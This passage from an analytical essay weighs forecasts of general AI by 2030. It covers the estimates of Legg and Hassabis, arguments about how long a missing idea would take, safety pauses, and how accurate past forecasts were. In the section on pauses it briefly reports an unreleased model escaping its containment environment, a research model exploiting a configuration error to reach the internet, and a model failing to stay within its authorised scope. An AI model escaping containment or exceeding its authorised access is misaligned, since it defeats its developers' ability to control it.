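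They trace these positions to three disputes: whether scaling existing designs is enough, how quickly capable AI would change the economy, and how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. Only the first bears directly on whether general intelligence exists by 2030. One version of that dispute also affects f. Some sceptics think that current systems can neither reach general intelligence nor invent the design that would. If they are right, people will have to find the missing idea, and automated research will help much less than its supporters expect.

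Sarma and colleagues suggest a test: watching what happens when a single training run costs $10 billion or more. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so the informative results would come from unfamiliar problems, questions about cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps. Designing such a test is an unsolved problem, because a model can appear to generalise when it is combining examples from its training data.

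Their review largely assumes that investment and progress continue, which amounts to setting c close to 1. It synthesises published work, and language models drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction. It also predates GPT-6 Astra. Its observation that people in the same organisation reach very different conclusions from the same data still holds, and Google DeepMind seems at first to be a clear example.

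### Legg and Hassabis

Shane Legg wrote on 25 November 2026 that he puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65%. In September he was still comfortable with 50% by 2028 and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Going from 50% to 65% requires evidence that is almost twice as likely if minimal AGI is that close as if it isn't. Legg gave no reason for the change, which came shortly after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and a run of mathematical results. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, those results included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpoge.

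Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind until August 2026 and is now its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He gave his best-known estimate, a 50% chance by 2030, in July 2025 (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He has since moved his date back and then forward again:

| Date | Hassabis's estimate |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 50% by 2030 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years away |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly 2029 |
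| October 2026 | Two to three years away |

The January estimate comes from Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026), the May one from Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) and the latest from Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Only the January estimate includes a probability. Hassabis also told Axios in May that he had chosen some of his wording to provoke more urgency, but he was referring to phrases such as "foothills of the singularity", not his dates.

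His target is much harder to meet than Legg's. He requires every cognitive ability that people have, including the ability to produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. He would test a candidate on tens of thousands of tasks, then give a few hundred of the world's leading experts a month or two to find an obvious flaw. In January he added physical skill, which may partly explain why he gave a later date that month. The October profile mentions only the brain's cognitive range.

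Legg's "full AGI" is close to this target, and he has said he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI would therefore arrive by the end of 2030 only if minimal AGI came before 2028 and the gap were near the short end of his range. If his 65% chance of minimal AGI by the end of 2027 is spread evenly over the 13 months to that date, and every gap from three to six years is equally likely, his figures imply about a 12% chance of full AGI by the end of 2030.

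That is far below Hassabis's 50%, so on the same target Hassabis is the more optimistic, and the difference in definition more than accounts for the apparent gap between them. This depends heavily on the three-to-six-year interval, which Legg gave before his latest forecast and may since have shortened. If the interval were two to four years, his forecast would imply at least a 50% chance of full AGI by the end of 2030, and there would be no difference in belief left to explain. If they do disagree, it is about how long AI will take to get from ordinary competence to the highest human achievements.

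Hassabis has also commented on s. In July 2025 he thought it about 50/50 whether scaling existing methods would be enough or new ideas were needed. By January he leaned towards thinking that "one or two more big breakthroughs" were needed, in areas such as continual learning, memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term planning. He was sure that large pretrained models would be a key component of the final system. In April he still named continual learning and memory as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

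His July figures are consistent with several values of f. If he gave continued progress a 90% chance, an overall forecast of 50% requires the part in brackets to be 0.56. His 50/50 estimate for current methods had no deadline, so the chance that they are enough by 2030 could be anything up to 50%. If that chance is 50%, f is 11%, and if it is 20%, f is 44%. He now expects AGI even sooner, so unless he has become much more confident in current methods, he must think the missing ideas are close.

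Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, accepts the strict definition of AGI that Hassabis gave in January but says that AGI is not even close and will not arrive this decade. Since both use the same definition, almost all of their disagreement is about the technology.

### How long a missing idea would take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander disputes the common view that AGI must be far off if it needs a new paradigm. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is another nine years. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, so the median wait for an advance as important as that is sixteen years.

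The median hides a substantial chance of a short wait. One version of the rule that matches his figures puts the chance of a new advance within t years at

t/(a + t)

where a is the age of the last one. The chance reaches 25% when t is a third of a. Alexander therefore gets a 25% chance within about three years for an advance as big as the transformer, and within about five for one as big as deep learning. The same formula gives these chances for 2030, counting from May 2026:

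| Size of the missing idea | Found by end of 2030 | Found by end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Like the transformer | 34% | 29% |
| Like deep learning | 22% | 18% |

The last column leaves a year to scale the idea up. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander says that developers spent most of that time building larger models and that the computing power now exists. He also expects growing numbers of researchers, and eventually AI itself, to make the wait shorter than Lindy's law predicts.

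Some readers replied that a technology's lineage is visible only in hindsight. This is a serious objection, because the estimate depends on which past advance it counts from. Counting from the reasoning models of 2024 gives about a 70% chance of a comparable advance by the end of 2030, while counting from the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network that Alexander dates to 1967, gives 7%. Nobody knows which of these the missing idea will resemble. Alexander's list also includes only advances that led to today's language models, and few of the specialists surveyed at the 2009 AGI conference would have drawn up that list.

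The rule also predicts only when some large advance will arrive, not whether it will provide what current systems lack. If only half of such advances would provide it, the 29% falls to about 15%. If AGI needs two separate ideas of that size, and the two searches are independent, it falls to about 8%. Alexander's argument therefore refutes the claim that needing a new idea means a delay of decades. A sceptic would need a specific reason to put f as low as 5%, but anyone who put it at 40% would need one too.

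Alexander adds that laboratories will not risk pursuing a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, after which progress resumes. But because the search would start only after scaling stopped, even a quick one could miss the 2030 deadline if scaling stopped working in 2029. At least one laboratory, DeepMind, has not waited. Hassabis said in July 2025 that about half of its resources went into new ideas.

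Splitting the forecast into s and f treats progress on current methods and the search for a new idea as separate, but the programmes use each other's results. Agents that fall just short of general intelligence could still speed up the search for whatever is missing, which would raise f.

Another link lowers the overall forecast. If current methods fail, that is a sign that general intelligence is hard to build, so a new idea is also less likely to succeed. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, with s = 0.7 and f = 0.6, or hard, with s = 0.1 and f = 0.2. Both averages are 0.4, as for the assessor who says "medium-high". But if current methods have failed, the chance that the problem is easy drops to 25%, and f drops to 0.3. The overall forecast is then 52% instead of 58%.

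### Pauses and calls to slow down

For most of the past decade, a forecaster estimating c could focus on money, chips and electricity. In 2026, developers began delaying their own work for safety reasons, which gave forecasters another factor to consider.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters reported in late September that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

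Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January at the earliest, because it wanted stronger safeguards first. This latest delay did not follow an incident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

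| Delay | Length | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | About two weeks for some training | Over |
| OpenAI's September training pause | 11 days | Over |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release shelved | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | At least six weeks | In force |

The September pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. None of these delays is long enough to change a forecast for 2030 by much. If someone's estimated chance of AGI rises by 12 percentage points a year around then, a six-week delay lowers the 2030 estimate by about 1.4 points. Shelving a release may not delay general intelligence at all, since the company still has the model and its developers can keep learning from it.

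New laws could have a much larger effect. Amodei has proposed five principles for US legislation, including audits, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, and what Mowshowitz (2026) calls a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A strict speed limit would hold back automated research more than any other programme. OpenAI has proposed capping how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and adjusting the cap as safety techniques improve (Yicai, *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发*, 2026). Because the cap would be above human level, it need not delay general intelligence. OpenAI has also suggested tracking progress by the perplexity of its pretrained models, a measure of prediction error (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*). All of these were still proposals in early December.

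ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. An effective US law is therefore a bigger threat to c than it first appears, since many people assume that Chinese companies would carry on at the same speed and the date of the first AGI would hardly change.

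Investment is still strong. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News, and Alphabet expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026 (Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026)). Sarma and colleagues treat spending on this scale as a forecast backed by money, but point out that companies may also spend because they fear falling behind a competitor. Such spending could stop quickly if investors lost confidence. They list tighter credit, public backlash, regulation, technical stagnation and shortages of computing power as possible causes of another "AI winter", a long period of little progress.

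A value of 0.9 for c leaves a 10% chance for all of these causes together, which looks slightly low now that the heads of two leading laboratories are asking for limits. Lowering c to 0.8 would reduce the higher forecast from 77% to 68% and the lower one from 58% to 51%. The assessors would still be 17 points apart, because they disagree about whether current methods are enough.

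## How accurate past forecasts were, and how to correct for their errors

People who disagree about whether current methods are enough are relying on judgement, so it would help to know whose judgement has been good. No forecast of when general intelligence will arrive has indisputably come true yet. The available evidence is predicted dates that have passed and forecasts on narrower questions, such as benchmark scores and revenue.

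### Early dates that passed

The founders of AI research expected quick results. According to Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference told the Rockefeller Foundation that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance in areas such as language use, self-improvement and creativity. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

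These failures are a biased sample. Until AGI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed is a failure, while forecasts of later dates, such as one made in 1970 for 2040, remain untested. Famous statements are also a poor guide to what most researchers believed. In Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the early 1970s, most respondents apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

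### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. They assigned a single date to each of the 95 that gave a timeline, using the midpoint of any range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had given similar timelines.

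They concluded that experts had no special skill at predicting when AGI will arrive, and gave a good reason for this. People become good at judgements when they soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, and nobody gets such feedback about the arrival of AGI. The predictions they collected did not support the popular explanation that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

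The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had used recorded how each person reached a prediction, not who the person was. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the shares by profession:

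| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The tendency to predict AI in about twenty years still holds, but mostly among people who work on AGI or write about the future. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and survey summaries from MIRI's collection, leaving 65 predictions. The typical prediction put AI 30 years away, but all six from before 1980 gave a shorter time, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, probably because people with striking views are keener to announce them.

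Forecasters can keep predicting general intelligence in twenty years without making a mistake. If the chance of success were always 3.4% a year, the median wait would always be twenty years. Repeating the prediction is a warning sign mainly when forecasters do so despite evidence that should change it.

### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts of nearer events can be scored. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of the tournament's 172. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

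| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly each result favours one group's expectations over the other's. Someone who trusted both groups equally beforehand should favour the experts by 2.3 to 1 after seeing the MATH result alone. Multiplying the three benchmark ratios gives about 17 to 1, or 95% trust in the experts. Including the IMO result raises the ratio to 65 to 1.

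Those products are far too large, because multiplying the ratios is only valid if the results are independent evidence. Language models improving faster than expected could have produced all of them. Suppose AI progress is either fast, in which case each benchmark result has a 55% chance, or slow, in which case each has a 5% chance. Experts give fast progress a 50% chance and superforecasters give it 14%. For any one benchmark, the experts' forecast is then 30% and the superforecasters' 12%, a ratio of 2.5, which is close to the actual ratios. Multiplying three such ratios gives 15.6. But the experts' chance of all three results together is 0.5 × 0.55³ + 0.5 × 0.05³ = 8.3%, and the superforecasters' is 2.3%, so the correct ratio is 3.6. That corresponds to 78% trust in the experts.

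Both groups were surprised, though the experts were less so. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a simple algorithm that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

Participants underestimated progress in some technologies but overestimated it in others. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

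### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A survey of 421 volunteers at the end of 2024 produced much better AI forecasts. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were unusually optimistic about the speed of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| At the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
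| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the main national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast for revenue was only about half the actual figure. Some of the gap probably came from an outdated starting figure, but even with the right one, the growth rates many respondents used would have given at most about $19 billion. One forecaster, who scored her own survey answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was also much too low on revenue but somewhat too high on benchmarks. The median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on two of them. The SWE-bench shortfall may be partly due to flaws in the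 benchmark. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI found that at least 82 of the 138 problems it examined (59.4%), out of 500 in the full set, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

The LEAP panel expected slower progress. Its median expert's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was out of date almost as soon as the survey closed. Jason Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's experts expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and its superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours in May.

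Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed his own and others' forecasts in October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI-assisted work made up 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is valid, that forecast was about 28 years too late.

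Todd traces his errors to two habits. He often chose a figure halfway between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one after it, but the faster trend continued. He also thought of benchmark gains in percentage points, although early progress tends to multiply. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so a comparable rise from 10% would be to 20%, not 12%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both.

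Todd and most of the panel correctly predicted that AI would not have caused a large change in GDP or employment by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but finds the lack of disruption more puzzling as a result. Forecasters who expected little to change at work could therefore have been accurate about jobs but inaccurate about AI's progress in mathematics.

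### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with many specific predictions, in April 2025. Its own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), compares how fast each quantity moved in 2025 with the pace in the scenario, and estimates that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

That figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. Averaging within categories first gives 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group prefers the category figures because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. Progress on time horizons was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because the graph published with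 the scenario contained an error.

In a later evaluation, AI Futures Project raised the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. The scenario takes AI from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. If everything continues at a constant fraction of the scenario's speed, dividing the months since April 2025 by that fraction gives new dates:

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
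|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 70% | Autumn 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

The calculation holds only if speed stays constant. For a speed of 65%, the group itself moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expects growth in computing power and staff to slow. The 2025 predictions also covered only the least dramatic part of the scenario, so it could be nearly on schedule for revenue and coding and still be wrong about what happens once coding is automated.

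### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven prominent predictions, five of them settled. It counts four as missed:

- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them.

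The one correct forecast was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win IMO gold by 2025. The success rate of one in five doesn't show how accurate company leaders generally are, because the site picks the loudest claims and uses two AI models to check its verdicts. Some of the failed forecasts were also much closer to correct than others. Musk's was plainly wrong. Amodei's was at least late, since even at Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code had only passed 80% by May 2026. Whether Altman's was wrong depends on what "join the workforce" means, because companies were already spending heavily on coding agents in 2025.

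Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. OpenAI did announce its research intern on time, though the company itself judged the result.

Hinton's error about radiologists is the most instructive. Their number in the US rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. In a June 2026 interview quoted by Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he said that cheaper interpretation had led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans. He was closer to right about the task of reading scans, for which regulators have approved about a hundred AI systems, than about the profession.

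### Correcting a forecast

The simplest correction is to adjust for a known bias. Suppose 30% of the events to which a group gave a 10% chance have happened. The group's odds of 1 to 9 should have been 3 to 7, which is 3.9 times as high. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Multiplying the odds by 3.9 would raise those figures to about 4% and 28%.

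The correction factor has to come from similar questions, and no question about AGI has yet resolved in favour of its arrival. Corrections based on the same tournament would raise forecasts for AI benchmarks and lower those for green hydrogen. Correcting for the errors in 1960s predictions would move forecast AGI dates later, while a correction based on the 2025 benchmark results would move them earlier.

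Another method is to give more weight to forecasters with better records. Weighting the two groups' forecasts of 1% and 9% equally gives 5%, and weighting them 22% and 78%, based on the corrected likelihood ratio, gives about 7%. No weighting can give an answer above 9%, so this method can't correct an error that both groups share. In the tournament, combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between forecasters did. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, while the gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations.

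Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners reconsider long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. It is useful to state the new probability as well, because this helps show how far the forecast must fall if the trigger doesn't occur. Many people plan to raise their forecasts after impressive results but have no plan to lower them after a quiet year. For example, someone might give AGI a 30% chance by 2030 and see a 40% chance that the trigger occurs by the end of 2027. If they would raise their AGI forecast to 50% when it occurs, they must lower it to about 17% if it doesn't, since 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 17% ≈ 30%.

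A forecast's accuracy can be measured only if someone can tell whether it came true. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition. The report is otherwise unusually careful about grading its predictions. It graded the previous year's ten as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong, and it requires a prediction to meet all its conditions. Its prediction about shopping by AI agents failed because online sales and advertising fell short of stated figures. Jason Lee points out that there is no such figure for AGI, so at the end of 2027 readers could disagree about whether the prediction came true, with no way to settle it. He allows that it may be more of a tenth-anniversary flourish than a forecast, and that any definition would largely decide whether it counted as correct.

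A usable forecast names a target, a deadline, a judge and a probability, as in "a 15% chance that most of the LEAP panel agrees by 31 December 2027 that its definition has been met". If a forecast lacks any of these, outsiders can sometimes supply them. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027 into a testable claim and gave it about a 6% chance.

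### From early benchmarks to early general intelligence

AI beat many benchmark forecasts, so AGI may also come earlier than forecast. How much earlier depends on whether AGI forecasts are off by a fixed number of years or by a fixed proportion of the wait, which the benchmarks cannot test. In August 2025, Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030. They reached 94% in September 2026, about four years early and in roughly a fifth of the expected time. The LEAP panel's median expert expects AGI in 2050, if it comes this century. Subtracting four years gives 2046, while cutting the remaining wait to a fifth gives 2031.

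In the 2024 survey, accuracy at forecasting benchmarks showed little relation to when people expected AGI. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores but were no more accurate than the rest. People with later dates did slightly better, though Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy likewise had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. This is less direct evidence about timelines, because someone can expect AGI soon and still think it safe.

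Forecasts of AGI can differ even when forecasters agree about benchmark results, because they disagree about what the benchmarks measure. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. He and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how strongly benchmark progress indicates progress towards AGI. Benchmarks favour well-defined tasks with checkable answers, which are also the tasks that developers can train on. Inferring general intelligence from early success on them could repeat, on a larger scale, Geoffrey Hinton's error of treating the ability to read scans as the ability to do a radiologist's job.

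Revenue is harder to dismiss than test scores, because customers pay for work they find useful. It grew faster than even optimistic forecasters expected. But a company can earn a great deal from coding agents that lack lasting memory and need supervision, so revenue is stronger evidence for useful AI than for general intelligence.

How much the early results should raise a forecast depends on how likely they would have been if AGI were still far away. Suppose they had a 90% chance of occurring if AGI will arrive by 2030. If they had only a 30% chance otherwise, they triple the odds of AGI by 2030, and a 20% forecast rises to 43%. If they had a 70% chance otherwise, because reinforcement learning on checkable tasks would probably have produced them anyway, the forecast rises only to 24%. The evidence supports a figure closer to 24%, because mathematics and coding improved much faster than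 reliability on messy work. Early success at learning a job over several months would justify a much larger increase.
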